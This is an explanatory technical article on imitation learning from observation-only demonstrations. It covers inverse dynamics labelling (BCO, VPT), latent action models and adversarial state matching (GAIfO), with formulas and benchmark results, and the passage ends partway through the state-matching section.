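# Imitation learning from observations alone, and learning rewards that extrapolate beyond the demonstrations

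## What the learner is shown and what is missing

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator may be a person, a robot or another program. The examples usually record the demonstrator's situation and action at each moment. In imitation from observation alone, the examples leave out the actions. The learner gets a video, or a log of positions and speeds, and has to produce comparable behaviour with its own motors or game controller.

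Demonstrators are also often mediocre, and a learner that copies them becomes mediocre too. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained programs on poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The programs often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A toy robot example introduces the terms needed to explain why plain copying could not have done this.

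### A robot learning to run

In Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a standard test task, a simulated two-dimensional animal has to run to the right as fast as it can. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. Here it is 17 numbers giving the height and tilt of the body, the angles of six joints, the rates at which all of these change, and the forward speed. An *action* is what the learner does at that moment, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque (turning force) on the thighs, shins and feet. The learner picks a new action every twentieth of a second of simulated time, and a run lasts 1,000 actions.

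A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Running a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and, if recorded, actions. A trajectory recorded only as states or images is an observation-only demonstration.

The *reward* is the score for a single step. For the cheetah it is

r = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques).

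A cheetah moving at 5 metres per second with every joint at full torque therefore earns 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 for that step. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, often with a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy's expected return is then

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over many runs. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. States, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

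The *true reward* is the score the demonstrator is trying to maximise, whether or not anyone has written it down. The cheetah's reward can be written in one line, but nobody has a comparable formula for tidying a kitchen. Researchers like test tasks because they know the true reward, so they can hide it from the learner and use it at the end to grade the result.

When a reward is available, the learner needs no demonstrator. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, collects rewards and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Most experiments on ranked demonstrations train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average from that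 state, and raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly. It also limits how far one round of updates can go. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 in a typical setting), moving it further in the direction the estimate favours no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. The negative average was due to a very bad result on the cheetah task. PPO needs an environment to practise in and a reward for every step, but it works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so a learned reward can replace the true one.

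### Cloning the behaviour or inferring the goal

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations without a reward is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which makes the demonstrator's choices as probable as possible. Cloning needs a recorded action for each state but no practice in the environment.

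The known weakness of behavioral cloning is drift. *Learning from Observation*, a 2025 survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, describes how one wrong action can carry the clone into a state that no demonstration contains, where its next action is little better than a guess. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) revisits a 2010 example by Ross and Bagnell in which a clone that errs with probability ε per step loses an amount proportional to ε times the square of the run's length. If each good step is worth one point, a run has 1,000 steps, and the clone errs once in 10,000 steps, then about one run in ten contains an error. If the clone recovers at once, the average loss per run is a tenth of a point. If it never recovers, each error loses half the run's points on average, and the average loss per run is close to 50 points.

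*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the demonstrator's goal. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) contrast the "how" of cloning with the "why" of inverse reinforcement learning. Cloning reproduces what the demonstrator did, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the behavior and then trains a policy on that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One of their procedures, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, starts with a random guess at the reward and a random policy. It compares the demonstrator's return under the guess with the return of every policy found so far, changes the reward to widen the demonstrator's lead, trains a new policy on the changed reward, adds it to the pool, and repeats.

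Inverse reinforcement learning requires more than cloning does. It needs demonstrations, a simulator or another way to try out policies, and enough computing power to solve a reinforcement learning problem on every round. It also needs some restriction on the form of the reward. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a weighted sum of features known in advance. Brown and colleagues point out that most versions that use neural networks still require the demonstrator's actions.

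### Why the actions are missing

Video is the main reason to study imitation from observations alone. A video of a cook shows where the hands went but not the commands that moved them. There is more of this footage than any robot laboratory could produce. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of human data for robot training, lists Egocentric-100K, a collection of 100,000 hours of first-person video from factories, largely without annotations. Recordings with actions are much scarcer. For *World Guidance* (2026), researchers gathered about 1,920 hours of recordings of people handling objects but used action labels for only 220 of them, because they thought this split was closer to real conditions.

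Software can estimate hand positions from footage and treat the estimates as actions, but the estimates are patchy. *Ego4WAM* (2026), a study of what matters in scaling up such video, notes that failed reconstructions and noisy hand tracks reduce the usable data. Even perfect hand tracks would be incomplete, because images cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a task requires, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*. For example, a hand holding a jar lightly and a hand gripping it hard can look the same on film.

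The demonstrator may also have a different body from the learner. Even a complete record of a person's muscle activity would not be a list of robot actions, because a human hand has no "close gripper" command. The same problem arises between robots. Burnwal and colleagues give the case of a slow robot that has to learn from a fast one, and add that two machines of the same make can respond differently to the same command because of a worn part, a low battery, a heavier load or a slippery floor. In such cases, an action that was right for the demonstrator may be wrong for the learner, so leaving out the actions loses less useful information than it would if both responded to commands in the same way.

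In other cases the actions existed but nobody could log them. A recording of somebody else's video game, for example, shows the screen but not which buttons the player pressed. By contrast, when a teacher guides a robot's arm through a task by hand, the robot can store both its joint angles and its torques.

### What their absence costs

Cloning no longer works without the demonstrator's actions, because those are the labels it trains on. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that a learner which never sees these actions cannot in general succeed from recordings alone, whereas one that does see them can. In the cheetah's case, a log of joint angles shows a leg swinging forward, but a learner that has never applied a torque cannot tell which torques produce that motion, so it has to practise.

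A learner that isn't shown the demonstrator's actions may have to practise a lot. In *MobILE*, Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) proved that a learner can need exponentially more samples without these actions than with them. They also showed that random experimenting isn't enough for near-optimal learning, which requires systematic exploration, meaning deliberate visits to states where the learner's predictions are unreliable. These are worst-case results, and a particular task can be much easier.

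More practice does not repair one further loss. If two sequences of actions produce the same states, an observation-only demonstration gives no reason to prefer either, so in general, as Kidambi and colleagues note, the learner cannot learn to optimise a score that depends on the actions themselves. The cheetah's reward has such a part, the penalty on large torques. When Brown and colleagues trained simulated robots on a reward learned from states, they added the standard torque penalty back by hand. (The penalty alone did not make the robots run, so the learned part was doing real work.)

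Recent results with real video are uneven. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on ten tabletop tasks, using a human video as the instruction. In uncluttered scenes, the two strongest policies closed a drawer in 98% and 100% of attempts, but stacked three cups in 12% and 8%. Missing actions cannot fully explain the poor results with the cups, since the benchmark also supplies robot trajectories for training. Gu and colleagues identify long tasks and tasks with little margin for error as the hard cases.

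### Why imitation stays near the demonstrator's level

Suppose the missing actions turned up tomorrow. A learner trained on them would still have trouble doing better than its demonstrator.

Cloning reproduces the demonstrator's flaws because its training objective is to match the recorded actions. If a cheetah runs at 2 metres per second and drags its back foot, the policy that best fits its actions will also run at that speed and drag the foot. Nothing in the data marks the drag as a mistake, and a clone that lifted the foot would score worse on the training objective.

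Inverse reinforcement learning looks more promising, because a learner that worked out that the cheetah was trying to go fast could go faster. But the standard method searches for a reward under which the cheetah's behaviour is optimal or close to it. A reward for speed alone would fail that test, since it would make a 2-metre-per-second shuffle far from optimal. The rewards that pass make shuffling at that speed close to optimal, and a policy trained perfectly on such a reward will shuffle. In Ng and Russell's procedure, if a faster gait turned up in the pool of policies, the next adjustment would favour rewards that score the demonstrator's shuffle above it.

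The aim is also far too easy to meet. Take a reward of zero in every state. Every policy then has a return of zero, no policy beats any other, and so the demonstrator is optimal, whatever the demonstrator did. Ng and Russell's formal condition gives the same answer. Take a task with finitely many states and label the demonstrator's choice in each state a₁. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, Pₐ the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I the identity matrix. The demonstrator is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

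(P_{a₁} − Pₐ)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The product (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R lists the return from each state if the learner follows the demonstrator from there on. The bracket in front of it compares where the demonstrator's action leads with where the alternative leads. If R = 0, the left side is zero and the condition holds. It also holds when every state earns the same constant c, because every state then has the return c/(1 − γ), wherever an action leads. Under either reward, any behavior is optimal, including that of a cheetah lying on its back.

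Ng and Russell knew this and added tie-breakers. Among the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal, they preferred those that separate the demonstrator's action most clearly from the next best one, and those that are small and nonzero in only a few states. Later methods use other tie-breakers, and how much ambiguity remains is a separate subject. None of these tie-breakers helps with the dragging foot, because each picks from rewards under which the demonstrator is already optimal. The maximum-entropy version, which favours the most random policy consistent with the demonstrations, can handle occasional mistakes but not a demonstrator who is bad throughout.

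An imitation learner can sometimes outperform its demonstrator. Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can be guaranteed to do so if it knows beforehand which features of a state are good and which are bad. This is a strong requirement, and Brown and colleagues add that the method depends on hand-made features. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list a few newer methods that try to refine what they copy, but say imitation is not generally meant to outdo the expert.

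Experiments partly support this argument. Brown and colleagues tested behavioural cloning from observation on eight Atari video games. This method guesses the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action that led from one state to the next, and then clones them. It scored below the average demonstration in all eight games. In Breakout the demonstrations averaged 14.5 points and the clone scored 13, about what the argument predicts. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, scored 0.28 in Breakout even with the actions supplied. That score is weak evidence for a cap, because earlier tests had found that methods of this kind fail on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations.

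### Two gaps, and the order of work

An observation-only demonstration lacks both the actions and the reward, and supplying one does not supply the other. A learner that recovers the actions can clone the demonstrator's behavior, including flaws such as a dragging foot. If it has a good reward, it hardly needs the demonstrator's actions, because reinforcement learning finds suitable torques by trial and error, though this takes a great deal of practice.

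The first problem is the missing actions. Existing methods either infer them from the changes between states or skip them and train the learner to visit the same states as the demonstrator. In both cases, the goal is to match the demonstrator's performance. Exceeding it requires knowing which demonstrations are better, and the demonstrations do not contain that information. Given a ranking, one can fit a reward that assigns higher returns to the better trajectories, which rules out the all-zero reward as soon as two trajectories differ in rank. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward. The last step is to test whether the learned reward still agrees with the true one on behaviour outside the data, since a policy that beats every demonstration must behave in ways the data does not cover.

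## Recovering the missing actions

An inverse dynamics model can fill in the missing actions, but it must first be trained on examples of what actions do. A learner can collect these by itself. The simulated cheetah, for instance, can apply random torques and log each state, the torques and the state that followed. A model fitted to that log can then label every step of a demonstration, after which cloning works as usual.

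### Behavioural cloning from observation

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, built a complete method (BCO) on this idea:

1. Explore. Run a random policy and store every triple (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state.
2. Fit the inverse dynamics model. Adjust its parameters θ to maximise the sum of log p_θ(a | s, s′) over the stored triples, which makes the actions the learner really took as probable as possible.
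3. Label the demonstrations. For each pair of successive states, take the action ã that the model rates most probable.
4. Clone. Train the policy on the demonstrations as in ordinary cloning, with ã in place of the recorded action.
5. If more practice is affordable, run the new policy, add its triples to the log and return to step 2.

The first two steps do not involve the demonstrator, so the learner can finish them before any demonstration arrives and reuse the model for later tasks. This only works if the model's inputs describe the learner's body and leave out anything specific to the task. In Reacher, for example, a simulated arm has to touch a target whose position changes from run to run. Torabi and colleagues gave the inverse dynamics model the arm's state but not the target's position.

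BCO was tested on four simulated tasks. Exploration took 1,000 steps for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 2,000 for MountainCar (getting a weak car up a hill), 5,000 for Reacher and 500,000 for Ant, a four-legged runner whose state has 111 numbers. BCO was compared with ordinary cloning and with two methods that interact with the environment after seeing the demonstration, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and feature expectation matching. Unlike BCO, all three were given the demonstrator's actions. BCO matched the demonstrator on CartPole, came close to GAIL on Ant, and beat GAIL on Reacher when demonstrations were few. GAIL and feature expectation matching needed at least 40 times as many steps in the environment to reach BCO's level. On MountainCar, BCO did worse than the other methods. The optional fifth step improved BCO's scores but required much more interaction,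 adding between 600,000 and 9.7 million environment steps on Ant, depending on the number of demonstrations and the length of each round.

BCO depends heavily on what the random policy does. Random torques make a cheetah twitch or tip over, so the log has no examples of galloping. The model still outputs torques for every frame of a galloping demonstration, but these are guesses, and the clone learns from them as if they were correct. The fifth step can fix this only if the clone gets close enough to galloping to record useful triples. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, point out that this is circular, because the clone must already be able to perform a sequence, or a similar one, to improve the labels for it.

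MountainCar may be a mild case of this. The car has to rock back and forth to gather speed, and 2,000 random steps probably contain few good climbs, though Torabi and colleagues don't explain the low score. The problem is much worse in the video game Minecraft, where collecting one log from a tree takes 60 attack actions in a row. A policy that attacks half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

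### Video PreTraining

In 2022, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the exploration problem by paying people to play Minecraft. Software recorded the contractors' key presses and mouse movements, and the best inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings. Human players reach most of the important parts of the game, so the team could train the model once without updating it later. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web and discarded footage from the wrong game mode or with additions such as a view of the player's face, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled all of this footage with actions, and the team trained a policy with half a billion parameters to imitate them.

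The labelling model works on a finished recording, so it can use the frames that follow an action, whereas a policy must choose its action before the consequences exist. For example, when a player opens the inventory, the next frame shows it on the screen, which makes the key press obvious. A model that saw only the earlier frames would have to guess what the player wanted. Baker and colleagues found that the labeller needed about a hundredth as much data as cloning to predict actions equally well. On held-out recordings, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

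In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) later measured how far ahead their labeller needed to see. Across six games, it got 39% of keyboard actions right with no future frames, 49% with 50 milliseconds of them and 73% with 100 milliseconds. Extending this to 200 milliseconds made little difference. But some actions require seeing much further ahead. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the example of copying text, where a labeller cannot identify the Cmd+C until the pasted text appears.

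The cloned Minecraft policy could chop trees and turn the wood into planks, but in an hour it made only 0.19 crafting tables on average, against 5.44 for the contractors. Its best-known achievement, making a diamond pickaxe, also required reinforcement learning. The team first trained the policy further by cloning on videos of the early game, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The resulting policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for the humans. Reinforcement learning from a random start earned almost no reward. Cloning made the policy good enough to earn rewards, and most of the improvement after that came from learning from them.

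The 1,962 hours of contractor data were more than needed. In a smaller test, the team trained labellers on different amounts of this data and cloned a policy from each one's labels. With less than 10 hours of data, the cloned policies crafted nothing. They improved quickly up to about 100 hours and hardly at all after that. Baker and colleagues estimated the cost of the necessary recordings at about $2,000.

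### Larger collections in 2025 and 2026

Later systems apply this method beyond a single game. Choi and colleagues trained one labeller on many games. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses software tutorials from YouTube. One model finds the moments when the user clicked, scrolled or typed, and another fills in where the user clicked or what they typed. The company Standard Intelligence uses screen recordings of all kinds for its model FDM-1.

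*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla et al., 2026) reads actions directly from gameplay videos, with little need for inference. Some players show a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. A model reads the actions from that picture, and it got 96% of button states right. The team hid the picture before training the policy so that the policy couldn't copy the actions from it.

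| System | Data for training the labeller | Footage it labelled |
|---|---|---|
| VPT, Baker and colleagues | 1,962 hours of play | about 70,000 hours of Minecraft |
| D2E, Choi and colleagues | 259 hours of play | 1,055 hours from 20 games |
| VideoAgentTrek, Lu and colleagues | logs of computer use from an existing collection | 39,000 videos, yielding 1.52 million steps |
| NitroGen, Magne and colleagues | 8 million artificial frames | 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games, after filtering |
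| FDM-1, Standard Intelligence | 40,000 hours of screen recordings | 11 million hours of screen recordings |

Standard Intelligence trained its policy on only a portion of the 11 million hours.

The extra labels usually helped, but by very different amounts. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labelled tutorials and then on human demonstrations. It completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, compared with 9.3% when trained on the demonstrations alone. The 15.8% also includes a gain from extra computation at test time. Magne and colleagues adapted their policy to games it had not trained on and compared it with one trained from scratch on the same data. The adapted policy's relative gain averaged 10% across different amounts of data and reached 52% on one type of task.

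Choi and colleagues found that adding machine-labelled footage lowered success on one robot test and raised it on another. They trained a model on desktop play and then adapted it to robot tasks. On a test of handling objects, success was 84.8% without the desktop training, 96.6% with the human recordings, and 92.2% when they added the machine-labelled footage. On a navigation test, the same footage raised success from 75.3% to 83.3%. They attribute the difference to handling objects depending more on precise supervision, and navigation more on planning. At Standard Intelligence, machine-labelled data beat contractor data for mouse control, but typing improved more slowly, which the company attributes to noise in the labels.

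Overall accuracy can hide such noise. In the racing game Trackmania, players press the accelerator four times as often as either steering key, so a labeller that always predicts "accelerate" gets a respectable score. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) therefore scored each key separately with F1, which equals 1 when a labeller finds every press and adds no false ones. Their best model, trained on just 25 minutes of Trackmania, was 94% accurate overall, with an F1 of 0.92 for the accelerator and 0.69 for the brake. The same method on an hour of Cyberpunk 2077 gave 91% accuracy but an F1 of only 0.54 for the key that moves right. More data would not remove every error of this kind, because some actions have little visible effect, such as steering when a car is pressed against a wall.

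Unfamiliar games are harder still. Without any training on the game, Choi and colleagues' labeller got 28% of keyboard actions right in Ogu and the Secret Forest and 48% in Battlefield 6. (They write 63% for Battlefield 6 in their text, and Pillai and colleagues repeat it, but in the detailed results that number belongs to vertical mouse movement.)

### Latent actions

All these labellers need recordings with real actions at the start. Latent action methods need them only later. They begin with video alone and learn a code, z, for whatever changed between one frame and the next.

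Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, describe a version called LAPO that many later systems build on. It trains two networks together. An inverse model takes a frame o and the next frame o′ and outputs the code. A forward model takes o and the code and predicts the next frame:

z = inverse(o, o′), ô′ = forward(o, z), minimising ‖ô′ − o′‖².

If z could hold unlimited information, the inverse model could copy the whole next frame into it, and the forward model could read it back out. LAPO prevents this by replacing each z with the nearest entry in a short list of permitted codes. The forward model already has the current frame, so a limited code is best used to describe the difference between the two frames. In a simple game, the most compact description of that difference is often the player's action. In Schmidt and Jiang's tests on 16 video games, the codes formed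 clusters that often matched the true actions closely, although the training had used no true actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a modified LAPO objective recovers suitable codes under certain conditions.

A policy then learns by cloning to output the code that the inverse model assigned to each video frame. Finally, a small decoder learns to translate codes into real actions, the only stage that needs labelled data. About 200 labelled transitions were enough for the decoded policy to outperform PPO trained from scratch for 4 million steps. The comparison somewhat favours LAPO, since it had a large supply of expert video and PPO had none.

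An earlier method, ILPO, from *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), learned a policy over a fixed set of codes, then matched the codes to real actions with a little practice. It clearly beat BCO in a platform game played from images, although some runs learned nothing. Schmidt and Jiang found that it failed when they trained it on more than one level of a game at once.

Two later systems learned latent actions from larger collections of video. LAPA, from *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024), labels video frames with codes and trains a vision-language model to predict the code from the current frame and a written instruction. This stage needs no robot actions, so it can use any video that has a description. Genie, from Google DeepMind, learned its codes from 30,000 hours of video and uses them to control a video generator, so a user can steer the scene by choosing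 codes. Steering a robot is harder, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that connecting such codes to commands a machine can execute is still a challenge.

### When the background captures the code

LAPO is trained to predict the next frame, whatever causes the change. If a crowd walks past behind the cheetah, it may change more pixels than the cheetah's legs do, and a narrow code will then improve the prediction more by describing the crowd than the legs.

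In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this on four simulated bodies, including the cheetah. They played videos in the background, shook the camera and varied the body's colour. They collected 5,000 trajectories per task and revealed the true actions for at most 128 of them, about 2.5%. Under these conditions LAPO did worse than cloning the few labelled trajectories, even though it had also learned from the unlabelled video. It also did worse than an inverse dynamics model trained on the labelled trajectories.

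LAOM, a modified version of LAPO, compares frames up to ten steps apart, predicts a compact summary of the next frame instead of its pixels, and drops the list of permitted codes. It also widens the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. This goes against the original reasoning, but if the model cannot tell the body from the background, a narrow code may leave out the action altogether, while a wide one has room for both. With these changes, a simple linear model could predict the true actions from the codes with one-eighth of the error. The final policies improved much less and were only slightly better than plain cloning.

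Using the labels earlier helped most. They are usually used only for the decoder, but Nikulin and colleagues also used them while learning the codes, by requiring that a linear formula could predict the true action from the code. This raised the final performance by a factor of 4.2 on average and beat every alternative on all four tasks. The result was still only 0.44 on a scale where cloning with all the true actions scores 1.

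*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) explains the weakness. The next frame depends partly on how the background changes. The forward model predicts that frame from only the current frame and the code, so any new information about the background must come from the code. For linear models, the paper proves that the best code under LAPO's objective always contains some of this information, provided the background varies enough.

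They also tested LAPA on pairs of robot videos that showed the same motion with different robot bodies. They computed a code from a current frame showing robot A and a next frame showing robot B, then gave the forward model that code and the current frame. The prediction looked like robot B, although a code that described only the motion should have produced robot A after the movement. The prediction was 7.3 decibels worse than normal when measured against the correct frame of robot A, which means roughly five times the squared error, but only 1.9 decibels worse when measured against the frame of robot B. The code contained information about the next frame's appearance, which the list of permitted codes was supposed to prevent. Nikulin and colleagues had seen no sign of such copying in their own experiments, but they used different models and data, and swapping the robots is a more direct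 test.

Lee and colleagues' analysis also explains why action labels help. The labels push the code to be the same whenever the action is the same, regardless of the background. An image encoder that responds less to the background also works, because it leaves less irrelevant change for the code to carry. Other researchers have looked for substitutes for the labels, and *LAFP* (2026) reviews several, including optical flow (an estimate of how each pixel moves) and the positions of the robot's joints. *Segment to Focus* (2026) aims to repair the codes without action labels at that stage.

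### Motions the robot cannot reproduce

Recovering the missing actions assumes that the robot can reproduce the demonstrated motion. A person can flick a wrist faster than a robot's motors can turn, in which case no command produces that motion. An inverse dynamics model still outputs a command, and behavioral cloning trains the policy to copy it.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, extended BCO to catch such cases. Their demonstrators hold a device shaped like the robot's two-fingered gripper, and cameras track its position and orientation. Beforehand, the robot follows random paths around its workspace, and from this experience the system learns both an inverse and a forward model. For each step of a demonstration, the inverse model proposes a command and the forward model predicts where the command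 would take the gripper. The feasibility of the step in one of the six components of the pose (three for position, three for orientation) is

f = exp(−|predicted − demonstrated| / σ),

where σ sets the tolerance. The overall score is the average over the six components. A perfect match scores 1, an error of σ in every component scores 0.37, and an error of 3σ scores 0.05.

The system gives demonstrators feedback on feasibility so that they can correct themselves. The handle vibrates when they exceed the robot's limits, and afterwards a coloured display shows which parts of the motion were infeasible. During policy learning, the system gives the infeasible parts less weight. In experiments with 15 participants and two tasks, imitation performance was more than 3.2 times as high with the feedback as without it.

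The score depends on how good the two models are, so a motion the robot can perform may still score badly if the robot never tried anything like it during its random paths. The feedback requires a demonstrator who is present and willing to try again. With existing video, only the reweighting is possible, and it reduces the amount of usable data. If the robot can reach the same states by a slower route, it may do better to ignore the demonstrator's actions and match the states.

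### Choosing between a labeller and latent actions

The choice between an inverse dynamics model and a latent code depends mostly on how many labelled actions one has. With about 100 hours of labelled recordings from a single game or program (7.2 million actions at Minecraft's 20 per second), an inverse dynamics model is the safer option. It predicts real key presses, so anyone can check them against held-out recordings, preferably key by key. A latent code can't be checked this directly until someone trains a decoder.

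At the other extreme, 200 labelled actions would be ten seconds of Minecraft, far too little to train a good labeller. With so few labels, latent actions make sense if little moves in the video apart from the demonstrator. If the background is busy, the labels should be used to learn the codes as well as the decoder. *LAFP* notes that several studies saw large benefits from labelling around 10% of the data, and Nikulin and colleagues managed with 2.5%. These percentages come from modest collections, however. For the 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, 2.5% would be 1,750 hours, many times what an inverse dynamics model needed.

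If no actions are labelled, the learner has to practise in the environment. It can explore, as in BCO, which works if it reaches states close to the demonstrator's. It can also start from a latent policy and learn, by trial and error, a decoder that maps the policy's codes to actions. Without labels or practice, it may still learn a policy over codes, but it cannot turn those codes into actions.

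There is little evidence about the middle ground, where one has a few hours of labels and a lot of messy video. *Pixels to Play* (2025), which presents a model for playing 3D games, used an inverse dynamics model because it was simple and scaled well, and left a direct comparison with latent actions for later.

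## Matching the demonstrator's states instead of its actions

In state matching, the learner adjusts its policy until it visits the same states as the demonstrator about equally often, without having to work out which actions the demonstrator took. This relies on the same states giving the same performance. For example, a cheetah whose body and legs pass through the same positions as the demonstrator's, at the same speeds, runs just as fast.

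### State visitation distributions

Comparing two policies in this way requires a measure of how often each one visits each state. The *state visitation distribution* of a policy π is

μ_π(s) = (1 − γ) [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …],

where P(s₂ = s), for example, is the probability of being in state s after two steps. As with rewards, γ gives later visits less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. The corresponding distribution for pairs of successive states is

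μ_π(s, s′) = μ_π(s) × Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a),

which is the weight on s times the probability of moving from s to s′.

Pairs of consecutive states carry information that single states can lack. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator moving clockwise around a circle. A learner moving anticlockwise can visit every position just as often, so its distribution of single states matches the demonstrator's, but its distribution of pairs does not. The problem is milder for the cheetah because its state includes its forward speed, which a single video frame does not show.

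### What is lost without the actions

In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) worked out exactly how matching state pairs differs from matching states and actions. They measured mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), which is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

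Write μ_L for the learner's distribution and μ_D for the demonstrator's. For either of them, the probability of a complete step can be factored in two ways:

μ(s, a, s′) = μ(s, a) P(s′|s, a) = μ(s, s′) μ(a|s, s′).

The last factor is the probability that action a was behind the change from s to s′. Now compare the learner's complete steps with the demonstrator's. With the first factoring, P(s′|s, a) cancels in the ratio, because both have the same body and environment, which leaves the mismatch in states and actions. With the second factoring, the logarithm of the product splits into a sum. Both routes give the same total, so

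KL(μ_L(s, a) ‖ μ_D(s, a)) = KL(μ_L(s, s′) ‖ μ_D(s, s′)) + KL(μ_L(a|s, s′) ‖ μ_D(a|s, s′)).

The terms on the right are the mismatch in transitions and the disagreement over which action caused each transition. State matching reduces the transition mismatch but does not account for the disagreement.

For example, suppose a robot can move one square along a corridor by either walking or jumping. The demonstrator walks 90% of the time and the learner 50%. Their transitions are identical, so the transition mismatch is zero, while the disagreement is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. This does no harm if the only goal is to reach the end of the corridor. But if walking uses one unit of energy and jumping uses three, the demonstrator uses 1.2 units per square on average and the learner uses 2.

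An inverse dynamics model doesn't solve this problem. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* that the most probable action behind a transition depends on the policy that produced the data. A model trained on data from a robot that walks and jumps equally often can't learn that the demonstrator prefers walking.

The disagreement disappears if only one action can produce each transition. Yang and colleagues checked this in a small grid world by varying the number of actions that led to the same neighbouring square. With one action per move, matching state pairs earned the same reward as matching states and actions. The gap in reward grew as they added actions.

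### Generative adversarial imitation from observation

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, turned state matching into a practical method, GAIfO. It adapts generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) by giving the classifier, or *discriminator*, pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and store its state pairs.
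2. Train the discriminator d(s, s′) to output values near 1 for the learner's pairs and near 0 for the demonstrator's. It does this by maximising the average of log d over the learner's pairs plus the average of log(1 − d) over the demonstrator's.
3. Use −log d(s, s′) as the reward for each step and improve the policy by reinforcement learning. Torabi and colleagues used trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO.

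The best possible discriminator outputs μ_L/(μ_L + μ_D), which makes the reward log(1 + μ_D/μ_L). The reward is 1.39 for a pair the demonstrator visits three times as often as the learner does, and 0.29 for a pair the demonstrator visits a third as often. The learner therefore moves towards the demonstrator's transitions. Once the two distributions match, the reward is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair, so it no longer favours any behaviour over another.

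Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated robots and pendulums. It did about as well as GAIL, although only GAIL had the demonstrator's actions, and it beat BCO on most tasks. They suggest that BCO's cloned policy drifted off course early, whereas GAIfO trains by running its own policy and can correct such errors. When they used images, they gave the discriminator three consecutive frames because one frame doesn't show speed. GAIfO then fell short of the demonstrator but matched a policy trained on images with the true reward, so the images may have limited its performance.

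Yang and colleagues got worse results from GAIfO on some harder tasks. The table gives the average true return over 50 runs. Their own method, IDDM, is GAIfO with an added bonus for varied states and actions.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCO | 4,557 | 1,266 | 563 |
| GAIfO with single states | 2,897 | 1,023 | −5,062 |
| GAIfO with state pairs | 3,955 | 1,021 | −1,415 |
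| IDDM | 5,699 | 3,301 | 2,800 |
| GAIL, given the actions | 6,279 | 3,250 | 5,509 |
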